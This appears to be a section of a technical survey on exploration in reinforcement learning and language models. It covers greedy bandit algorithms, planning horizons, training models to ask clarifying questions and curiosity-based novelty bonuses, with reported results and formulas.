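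AI agents that share a record of results but optimize only for their current task are in much the same position as these agents.

### When the results an agent sees are enough

Greedy choice works if playing the wrong arm shows that it is wrong. For example, suppose an agent knows that the success rates of two arms add up to 1. If it keeps playing an arm that succeeds 40 percent of the time, it can infer that the other succeeds 60 percent of the time, and it switches.

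*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) proves that greedy choice succeeds exactly when, for every inferior arm, learning that arm's average payoff would be enough to show that it is inferior, given what the agent knows about how payoffs are related. Regret then grows only logarithmically, whatever data the agent starts with. If the condition fails, an agent that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive probability of playing an inferior arm forever. The proof covers every problem with a finite number of possible payoff patterns, and a less complete version covers problems with infinitely many.

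When the condition fails, there is a *decoy*, a false theory of the payoffs that correctly predicts an inferior arm's payoff but implies that arm is the best. For example, a machine might have two switches, each of which counts as +1 when up and −1 when down. The payoff is 0.5 times the first switch plus 0.2 times the second, so the best setting is both up, which pays 0.7. An agent that believes the two effects are 0.2 and −0.1 puts the first switch up and the second down. It expects 0.3 and gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so nothing it sees contradicts its theory. Knowing that the payoff is a weighted sum of the switches doesn't prevent this. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all linear problems like this one, and for almost all problems in which the agent knows only that similar options have similar payoffs.

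When the condition holds, the problem is so easy that any algorithm succeeds if it stops playing arms it has already shown to be inferior. The success of greedy choice in these cases therefore doesn't show that it is a good way to learn.

Changing circumstances can also make an agent explore without trying to. For example, a news site might show each visitor one of several articles, where interest in an article is a weighted sum of features such as length and topic. Because the available articles change daily, even a site that always shows the article that looks best will eventually show enough combinations of features to learn each feature's weight. Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice succeeds in linear problems like this if each option's features vary in enough independent ways. Even slight variation is enough, though learning is then slower. If the variation is random and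 of size σ, regret after T choices is known to be at most roughly √T/σ.

The variation has to cover every feature that matters. If a feature appears only in one option that looks bad, the site may never choose that option and so never learn the feature's weight. Varied circumstances also help little if the only known pattern is that similar articles attract similar interest, because the site can then learn almost nothing about long political essays from the results for short sports reports. Greedy choice fails in almost all problems of that kind too.

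A greedy agent can also do well when it has a very large number of good options. If the number of arms is much larger than √T and their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy regret grows more slowly than T. With 10,000 choices and 1,000 arms, for example, about 50 arms have success rates above 0.95. The agent will wrongly abandon some of them after unlucky results, but it only needs one to keep a good record, and that one will be nearly as good as the best. With two arms, a single mistake of this kind can leave the agent with a much worse option.

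### Exploration learned from reward alone

The agents so far followed a fixed rule. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether training for reward alone could produce an agent that explores. They used *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and so learns how to learn a new one. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The environment stayed the same for a block of 30 episodes on average and then changed. Information the agent gathered early in a block could therefore help it later, but it received no reward for gathering that information.

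They scored agents on a scale from 0 for random behavior to 1 for an agent that always makes the best choice. In a bandit with three arms, the trained agent scored 0.704. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible reward for each arm from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest one, scored 0.614. They also tested the agent in a *gridworld*, a small map where it had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t, so shorter routes earned more. The agent scored 0.670.

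Rentschler and Roberts then shortened the blocks and, separately, the agent's memory, which they measured in tokens.

| Mean episodes per block | Memory in tokens | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |

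They conclude that exploration requires both tasks that recur and a memory long enough to use what earlier episodes revealed. The results for short blocks are weaker evidence than they look, because even a perfect explorer would score lower with so little time to use what it learns. Thompson sampling's score also fell to about zero in the bandit when blocks averaged one episode. The memory results are more informative, because the opportunities in the environment stayed the same. The agent's score collapsed when its memory was cut to 256 tokens in the gridworld, but only at 32 tokens in the bandit, because gridworld episodes use more tokens.

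The most surprising result came when Rentschler and Roberts shortened the horizon. In their main experiments, the agent discounted the next episode's rewards by a factor of 0.9. They then set this factor to 0, so training gave an action no credit for anything it made possible in later episodes. In the bandit, this left only the immediate reward, yet the agent still appeared to explore and its score hardly changed. In the gridworld, the agent could still plan within an episode, but its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. This drop is unlikely to be chance, given 95 percent margins of 0.074 and 0.089, and it means the agent lost about two-fifths of its advantage over random behavior.

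Rentschler and Roberts propose *pseudo-Thompson sampling* as an explanation for the bandit result. A network trained to predict immediate reward should learn each arm's average payoff, and choosing the highest average is ordinary greedy choice. But a language model's estimates also depend on accidental details of the record it reads. If its estimates vary more when there is little evidence about an arm, they act like random draws from a range of plausible payoffs, and picking the highest estimate resembles Thompson sampling. In the gridworld, this effect can't fully replace credit for later episodes. They suggest this is because each estimate there has to cover a whole sequence of steps, which makes it harder to get right.

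Rentschler and Roberts repeated the same bandit with different random records in the agent's memory, and found that its choices varied widely at first and became more uniform as results came in. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a greedy agent that broke ties at random would show the same pattern. A better test would compare arms with equal average payoffs so far and check whether the agent's estimates vary more for the arms it has tried less often. Rentschler and Roberts themselves say the mechanism lacks a theoretical basis.

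The experiment shows that an agent trained only for immediate reward can explore after training on exploratory data collected for it, but not that it would have collected such data itself. Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random, and before each test they filled the agent's memory with more random behavior. During training, the agent therefore saw the results of every arm, regardless of which it would have chosen. The customers in the review model fail because their own choices determine which results they see, and training on random data removes that link.

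The gridworld agents did not always explore well either. Some never found the goal, some found one early by luck and stopped looking, and some wasted many steps walking into walls. During the first three episodes on one map, which Rentschler and Roberts examined over ten trials, the agents spent 85 percent of their steps on the starting square and the one next to it.

### When planning less far ahead works better

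A long horizon also has a disadvantage when the agent's model of the world is poor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate a plan from the one the agent uses to make it. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and estimated how each environment worked using between 2 and 20 samples of every action in every situation. They then planned with a range of discount factors and evaluated every plan at γ = 0.99.

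Plans performed steadily better in the estimated model as the planning horizon grew. In the real environment, they improved only up to an intermediate discount factor γ and then got worse. The best γ was higher when the agent had more data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as *overfitting*, or fitting chance features of the data. At γ = 0, mistakes about where actions lead can't affect a plan, and only one policy can be optimal for given rewards, apart from ties. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where actions lead. With ten situations and two actions, the number grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. From this larger set, a farsighted planner picks the policy that best suits its estimates, including their errors.

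They also prove a limit on the loss that holds with high probability. In simplified notation, it is

loss ≤ R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √(C/2n).

Here γ₀ is the discount factor used for judging, γ is the one used for planning, R is the largest possible reward and n is the number of samples of each action in each situation. C increases with the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The formula explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is a poor guide to which one because it allows for the worst case and usually overstates the loss.

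Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give a more precise limit that takes the environment into account. Planning with a short horizon loses little if actions have little effect on which situation comes next, or if all situations are about equally valuable. If actions have no effect on later situations, planning at γ = 0 loses nothing. Their example is a recommender system in which today's suggestions don't affect the results of tomorrow's. Their results also support shorter horizons for agents that can't observe everything relevant about their situation, which is common in practice.

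Learning algorithms can also become unreliable at long horizons. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to learn a task properly when γ was above 0.99, although the task had a fixed end. The paper's method keeps γ lower and learns a substitute reward, so a short-sighted planner still does well over the whole task. At γ = 0.99, the highest value at which TD3 worked, the method raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

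These results favor a shorter horizon for using data, but not for deciding which data to collect. Jiang and colleagues sampled every action in every situation equally often in some experiments and acted at random in others, so the planner's preferences never affected what it could learn. A short-sighted planner that had to collect its own data might never try the actions whose results would make a longer horizon worth using.

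## Questions, searches and experiments by language models

A language model collects some of its own data as it works. It finds out what a user meant only if it asks, and what a second search would return only if it runs one. Researchers have measured how often models skip these steps, and several groups have based rewards on more than the next reply to see whether models then ask and search more. Most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the information available to the judge, so a longer horizon explains only part of the improvement.

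### Why a reward for the next reply favors answering

Suppose a user asks when the football season starts, and is equally likely to mean soccer or American football. The model knows both dates. If it guesses the sport, it is right half the time, so guessing is worth 0.5. If it asks which sport the user means, it can answer correctly in its next reply, so asking is worth 0.9 over the two replies, after subtracting 0.1 for the user's time. If the reward covers only the first reply, asking earns 0, and training on that reward teaches the model to guess. If 95 percent of users mean soccer, guessing soccer is worth 0.95, which is better than asking even when the reward covers both replies.

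Developers usually collect human ratings by asking annotators to rank possible next replies in a conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models seldom ask clarifying questions. An annotator who sees only the question can't easily tell how much it will help, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning of the request.

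Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how often seven models ask a question before acting on a vague request. They took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed first the goal and then the details. For example, a request to summarize an article in five points about its economic implications was reduced to a request to work on the article. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked a question first in 10.8 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6 percent. The four open models did so in less than 4 percent, and larger models had no consistent advantage.

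An instruction that encouraged questions raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-27B asked them from 1.6 to 38.4 percent on requests without a clear goal, so inability doesn't explain the low rates. But the instruction also raised the rate on complete requests from 1.6 to 42.8 percent, so the model asked more without becoming much better at telling when it needed to. The low rates are consistent with training that rewarded single replies, and equally consistent with training on example conversations in which assistants rarely ask anything.

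### Scoring a question by the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed how training ranks a model's questions. They started with factual queries to which annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what a different user wanted. The model wrote six clarifying questions for each query. A second model, playing each user in turn, replied to every question, and a third gave a final answer. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the questions with higher scores.

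For comparison, they ranked the same questions with a standard reward model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The table gives the results on 1,960 test queries as F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missing and wrong answers.

| Base model | No ranking | Ranked by the question alone | Ranked by the answer it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
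| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by the later answer was better by four to six points in every case. But the horizon wasn't the only difference, because the new score also used the correct answers, which the standard reward model didn't have. A third method shows that differences other than the horizon matter. It had the same horizon and used the same correct answers, but scored each question by how probable those answers became rather than by whether the model gave them. With Llama 2 it reached only 27.2, less than ranking by the question alone.

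The simulated users may also have been too helpful. They knew the answer they wanted, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't give. Such hints could explain why training on later answers raised the score even on unambiguous queries, from 31.0 to 38.3 with Llama 2. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude instead that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general.

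CollabLLM, a training method by Wu and colleagues that simulates the next few turns of a conversation, provides a better test of the horizon's effect. It scores a conversation as task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The researchers applied this score either to the reply alone or to the conversation one, two or three turns later. In a document-editing task, all three longer horizons gave better results than scoring the reply alone, and adding turns generally helped.

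In one example, a user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply is a question about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Adding the terms for engagement and length put the question slightly ahead. The question won by a wide margin only when the score included simulated later turns, especially two or three of them.

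The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, also did better than the untrained one with real people. In a study where 201 participants wrote documents with an AI assistant, it raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. These differences reflect the whole training program, not just the longer horizon, because the untrained model had not been given the same training with a short horizon.

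A longer horizon rewards a model for asking useful questions, but the model still has to recognize when a question is useful. After training on coding conversations, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions in a different test, up from 16 percent. But it also answered fewer clear questions directly, down from 90 to 72 percent. Some participants in the user study complained that it asked for information they had already given. Zhang, Knox and Choi had similar difficulty training one model to choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, its F1 was 24.3, below the 32.8 of the model that always asked.

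### Answers that come too early

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, found that this training makes models answer too early. They tested models in conversations where a simulated user states a math problem vaguely and supplies the missing conditions over several turns. The training made early attempts more common, but models that made their first attempt later were more often right in the end, probably because models seldom drop the assumptions they make in an early attempt.

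The short horizon may not be the cause here, because the standard training problems included all the necessary information, and asking a question would have been useless at any horizon. Wang and colleagues' remedy kept the short horizon but changed the problems and the reward. They had another model delete one or two conditions from some problems, and gave a reward of 1 to any response to these problems that asked a question, expressed doubt or declined to answer.

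For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy at the end of the conversation was 35.4 percent before training, 47.2 percent after standard training and 55.4 percent with the new reward. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 17.0, 26.1 and 32.8 percent. Standard training raised accuracy despite the early answers because the models became better at math. The paper's headline gain of 75 percent is relative to the untrained models. Relative to standard training, the gain was 17 percent for the larger model and 26 percent for the smaller one. Models also can't learn which question to ask from the new reward, since a refusal receives the same reward as a well-chosen question.

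Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, lengthened the horizon by training Qwen3-1.7B on conversations that revealed a problem in up to five parts and rewarding only the answer at the end. The model's accuracy in such conversations, as a percentage of its accuracy when it saw the whole problem at once, rose from 58.8 to 64.3. But when the problem was still unsolvable, the model held back from answering in 17.4 percent of cases, down from 23.0 percent.

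An early guess lowers that reward only if it makes the final answer wrong, and waiting doesn't raise it because the user reveals the next part whatever the model does. Li and colleagues then ended a tenth of the training conversations before the problem was solvable and rewarded the model for abstaining in those conversations. The accuracy measure rose to 71.9 and the abstention rate to 68.4 percent. When they cut half the conversations short, the model abstained from 92.8 percent of unsolvable problems, but the accuracy measure fell to 27.4 because the model had learned to abstain from solvable ones too.

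### Paying for information now and later

The method that Zhang, Bao and colleagues propose, DialogGRPO, combines an immediate payment for information with an estimate of its later value. They first had a strong model write several possible questions at each point in a conversation, and recorded what a simulated user would reveal in response. This gave them a map of possible conversations. They then scored each useful question as

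score = α × min(new facts, cap) + average later result.

The first term rewards each missing fact that the question recovers, up to a limit. To compute the second, the method samples several continuations of the conversation from the map and scores each by how well the recovered facts cover what the user wanted, minus a small penalty per turn. Training compares each question with the others available at the same point, so the model learns which question is best given the information already gathered.

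DialogGRPO increased how often Qwen3.5-27B asked a question when a request was vague, to between 88 and 91 percent of the time. The model asked on only 5.2 percent of complete requests. The researchers also trained the model with each term removed. Coverage measures how well the final answer matches the full request, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Coverage, goal missing | Facts per turn, goal missing | Coverage, goal and details missing | Facts per turn, goal and details missing |
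|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Immediate term only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Later term only | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The immediate term alone produced 60 percent of the improvement in coverage on the first kind of request and 76 percent on the second, so a model can get most of the benefit by seeking information greedily, without planning further ahead. Adding the later term raised coverage by another 0.06 or 0.07 but hardly changed the number of facts per turn. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the increase to foresight, since a model without the later term picks the questions that look best at the moment. But the later term is also the only one that measures the quality of the final answer, so removing it changes the model's goal as well as its horizon.

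The simulated user in these tests reveals a fact whenever the model asks for it. Real users give partial answers, change the subject or lose patience, so the researchers regard their gains as an upper bound.

### Not knowing what to ask

Models are also bad at asking questions when nothing in the task discourages it. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems in which a known number of missing facts, k, together determine the answer. In one example, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers is enough to identify it, so k is 3.

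Researchers asked models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, how many facts were missing from logic problems. The models almost never replied that nothing was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also had trouble picking out the missing facts. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40 percent of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20 percent of problems with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

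A short horizon can't easily explain these errors, because estimating how many facts are missing, or listing them, doesn't require giving up any immediate reward. The models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied every missing fact, so weak reasoning from complete information wasn't the cause either. They misjudged what they needed to know. An agent that believes one more fact is enough to solve a problem will stop after one question, however much it values the future.

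Persistence helped the models recover from such mistakes. Huang and colleagues compared conversations about logic problems with two or three missing facts. Some began with a useful question, and others began with a useless question followed by a useful one. For 12 of 14 models, the rates at which the model obtained enough information in the two groups were within five percentage points. The correlation between a model's success and the number of turns it took rose with the number of missing facts, from 0.19 with one to 0.66 with the largest number tested.

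### Credit for later attempts

An agent that may try the same task several times can use the first attempt to explore. If training rewards each attempt separately, a failed game of Minesweeper earns nothing, even if it reveals where the mines are. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on series of up to three attempts and gave each attempt credit for the rewards of later ones:

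credit = own reward + 0.6 × next reward + 0.36 × the one after.

This raised success rates over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop. But the agent could also read its earlier attempts and write notes on what went wrong, while ordinary training treated each attempt as independent. The gains therefore combine the effects of memory and a longer horizon.

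*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. Its agent, MR-Search, answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer, it reviews what it did and tries again, without finding out whether the answer was right. In training, each attempt gets credit for its own answer and undiscounted credit for all later ones. The researchers then set the discount factor γ to 0, which removed the credit for later answers but kept the repeated attempts and reviews.

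With a 7-billion-parameter model, an agent trained on single attempts averaged 43.5 percent accuracy over seven sets of questions. MR-Search averaged 43.8 percent at γ = 0 and 46.0 percent in its full form. Memory and review therefore added only 0.3 percentage points when training gave no credit for later answers.

The difference was clearest for questions that require combining several facts. On the four sets of these questions, the averages were 37.3, 37.0 and 39.4 percent. On the three sets of questions that need only one fact, they were 51.8, 52.9 and 54.7 percent, so the short-horizon version kept some of the gain there. The horizon's effect is small in absolute terms, and Xiao and colleagues give no margins of error for this comparison.

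A reward for the first answer gives the agent some reason to settle for what it has, even if later answers also earn credit. Xiao and colleagues removed the rewards for the first two attempts so that the agent could explore without trying to answer well. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 43.2 percent on their hardest set, which requires long searches, but fell on the other seven, in one case from 43.6 to 39.4 percent. When a question needs little exploration, the guidance from rewards for early answers appears to help more than the distraction hurts.

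### Greedy choices in bandits

Language models also neglect exploration in simple bandits. Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3 showed no directed exploration in the Horizon Task, where people explore more when they have more choices ahead. A year later, *CogBench* included the task in a set of psychology experiments for comparing language models. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

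In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined why language models explore too little. They gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model written descriptions of bandit problems in which the model chose an arm 50 times, and told it to maximize total reward. With ten arms available, the smallest model tried 40 percent of them on average, and the two larger models tried 65 percent. The models did nearly all of this exploration in their first ten choices, then kept choosing the best arm they had tried.

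Some of the apparent greed was imitation. When one arm appeared many times in the record of past choices, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose that arm 96 percent of the time, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 percent of the time and was greedy instead. Copying the most frequent choice is probably a habit from training to predict text, and has nothing to do with how far ahead a model counts rewards.

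The largest model's failures are harder to explain. Schmied and colleagues had it write out UCB, the standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average, then calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly identified the highest-scoring arm 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21 percent of the time and the best arm it had already tried 58 percent of the time. The researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. Ignorance can't explain the gap, because the model had already worked out the right choice. A short horizon might explain it, but so might a tendency to pick options with a good record regardless of the reasoning the model has just written.

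Reinforcement learning reduced the problem. The researchers trained the smaller models with a horizon that covered the rest of the game, crediting each choice with all the rewards that followed. The smallest model's exploration fell during the first 10,000 updates and then rose. After 30,000 updates, the model tried about half the arms, 12 percentage points more than before training. A bonus for trying new arms raised this to 70 percent. A full-length horizon alone was therefore not enough to make the model explore well, at least with that amount of training.

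Two other remedies worked better. Forcing the models to try every arm once brought the largest one close to UCB's performance, which shows that it could use information well once it had it. Training the smallest model to imitate UCB's choices made it perform similarly to UCB, so even a small model can carry out a good exploration strategy, though it doesn't readily discover one from reward alone.

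### Choosing experiments

Frontier models are rapidly getting better at choosing experiments. For *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of this skill, P-Zero Research tested 20 models released since 2023 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. The score measures how efficiently the experiments use computing, so a model that reaches a given result with half as much scores twice as high.

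The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This progress doesn't show that the models' horizons have lengthened, because the experiments in *TasteVal* bring benefits within the same task, and even an agent whose horizon ends with the task has reason to run them. The test doesn't measure whether a model would run an experiment that mainly helps with later projects.

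## Curiosity and novelty bonuses

A designer who can't lengthen an agent's horizon can instead pay the agent to explore. A *novelty bonus*, or curiosity reward, is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar or poorly predicted situations. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the usual formula:

reward = task reward + β × bonus.

The constant β sets how much the novelty bonus counts relative to the task reward. The agent receives the bonus as soon as it reaches something new, but the real benefit of a discovery may come much later or never.

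### How agents measure novelty

In a small environment, an agent can count how many times it has tried each action in each situation. The standard bonus is β/√N, where N is that count. The error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus shrinks in proportion to the agent's uncertainty. The optimistic customers in the review model add a term of the same form to a product's rating.

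Counting fails in a video game, because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones and so has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Their method keeps a model that assigns each screen a probability, given the screens seen so far, and checks how much one more sighting would raise it. If the probability is ρ before the sighting and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is

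ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one sighting raises the probability from 1 to 2 percent, the pseudo-count is about 1 and the screen is nearly new. If it raises the probability only to 1.1 percent, the pseudo-count is about 10.

The landmark test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Most earlier agents averaged a score close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames of training.

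*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) bases the bonus on prediction error. The agent learns to predict the result of each action, and its bonus is proportional to the squared error. If it had to predict every pixel, it would keep earning bonuses for watching leaves move in the wind, because it could never predict their movement exactly. The method therefore trains a network to infer, from two successive screens, which action the agent took. The network doesn't need to represent things that the agent's actions don't affect. The bonus counts only errors in predicting this network's features, so it largely ignores those things.

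They tested the method in a maze from the game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the shortest route took 270 steps, an agent without a bonus never learned to find the vest and the curious agent always did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in 66 percent of training runs. Trained on curiosity alone, an agent also got through more than 30 percent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

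Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as the only reward. The best version scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, though in a few games curious agents did worse than random ones. The agents learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the familiar start of the game. The researchers suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results may depend on the games as much as on the method.

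In the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler bonus in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They set up a neural network with random weights and never train it. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each screen the agent sees, and its prediction error is the bonus. The second network predicts well only for screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new kind of screen. The table gives the average final scores in six games where rewards are hard to find.

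| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The new bonus made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. It was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One drawback is that the error doesn't correspond to a number of visits, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out. How fast the error fades depends on how the second network learns.

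A fourth kind of bonus pays for *information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. *VIME* (2016) applied it to a learned model of the environment. In the notation of *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018), a related method, the reward is

task reward + η × D(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

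In the earlier bandit example, an unknown arm is good with probability 0.3, and one trial reveals whether it is. The trial's information gain is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if the arm is good and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it is bad, which averages 0.61. Trying the arm reduces immediate reward by 0.2, so even an agent with γ = 0 tries it if the bonus weight η is above 0.2/0.61, or about 0.33. After the trial, the agent has nothing left to learn about the arm, so the bonus disappears.

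If the arm instead gives a reward of either 0.4 or 0, with the same odds as before, a trial yields as much information, but neither result could make the arm better than the safe one, which gives 0.5. An agent with η above 0.62 still tries it, because the bonus depends on the quantity of information regardless of its use.

Bellemare and colleagues also show that information gain is never more than 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. They cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking this fast can guarantee near-optimal exploration. After 100 visits, a 1/N bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its original size, compared with a tenth for 1/√N, so an agent using 1/N may give up on an option too early.

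### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a theory of what all these bonuses do. They start from an ideal learner, which plans through its own future learning, as in backward induction over beliefs. If V(s, h) is the value to this learner of being in situation s with experience h, and h₀ is its experience at the start, then

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀).

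The bracket is the *value of information*, the amount by which experience has changed what the learner can expect from s. The last term is the *value of opportunity*, what s would be worth to a learner that had found out nothing. For example, being near a known goal is a valuable opportunity, while having searched an empty part of a maze is valuable information because the learner can concentrate its search on the rest.

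Their main example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each step of eating yields 21. A nearby bush yields 150 a step with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. Moving from one plant to the other costs 5. At γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Going to the bush, taking a bite and then settling on the better plant is worth

−5 + 0.95 × [0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (0 − 4.75 + 379.05)] ≈ 600,

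so the ideal caterpillar checks the bush.

The definition applies to news that reaches the caterpillar while it is still on the weed. If it learns that the bush is rich, its prospects rise from 600 to 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. If it learns that the bush is empty, its prospects fall to 420, so the information is worth −180. The average, weighted by the odds, is 62.5. A piece of news can have a negative value, even though free information never has a negative value on average.

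Many common algorithms would leave the caterpillar on the weed, even with γ = 0.95 and the correct odds, because they plan with fixed beliefs. The caterpillar would assume that the bush yields its average, 0.1 × 150 = 15 a step, and calculate that moving there permanently is worth only 280.

A novelty bonus can correct this mistake by standing in for the value of information, which the algorithm leaves out. If the caterpillar's beliefs are held fixed, going to the bush for one bite and then returning to the weed for good is worth about 365, which is 55 less than staying at the weed. The bite comes one step after the move, so a one-time bonus of more than 55/0.95, or about 58, makes the trip look worthwhile. If the bush turns out to be rich, the caterpillar revises its plan and stays there.

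Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by which of the two values they correct. Bonuses based on counts, prediction error or information gain signal the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a goal signals the value of opportunity, which helps an agent that hasn't discovered that the goal is worth reaching. A few bonuses signal both, such as empowerment, which rewards an agent for keeping influence over its surroundings.

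### A bonus still needs a horizon

The caterpillar that ignored its own future learning had a long horizon, but one with γ = 0 considers only immediate rewards. Eating now yields 21 and moving yields −5, so a bonus for the first bite of the bush has no effect while the caterpillar is on the weed. The designer would have to attach a bonus of more than 26 to the move itself. If the bush then proved empty, the caterpillar couldn't use that information. It would stay there and starve, because eating nothing yields 0 and going back yields −5.

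By the same calculation as before, the trip is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.815, even for an ideal learner that values information correctly.

A novelty bonus has less influence on a short-horizon agent when the novelty is far away. Suppose the nearest novelty lies 20 familiar steps away. The agent discounts the bonus for reaching it by γ²⁰, which leaves 82 percent of its value at γ = 0.99, 12 percent at γ = 0.9 and nothing at γ = 0. A one-step agent with a count-based bonus keeps moving to whichever neighboring situation it has visited least, so it may eventually reach the novelty, but without planning to. Most curiosity methods thus replace the difficult part of exploration, reasoning about what one will know later, and leave the ordinary planning to the agent. The standard count-based method, for example, adds the bonus inside an equation that already includes γ times the value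 of the next situation.

The work on random network distillation partly supports this. Reinforcement learning usually stops counting rewards at "game over", which makes agents undervalue a risky jump toward a secret room. A curious human player who dies in the attempt loses only the time it takes to play back to the same point. When Burda and colleagues counted novelty bonuses past the end of a game, agents trained on novelty alone found more rooms. They still stopped counting points at game over, because an agent could otherwise collect an early reward, die and repeat this forever.

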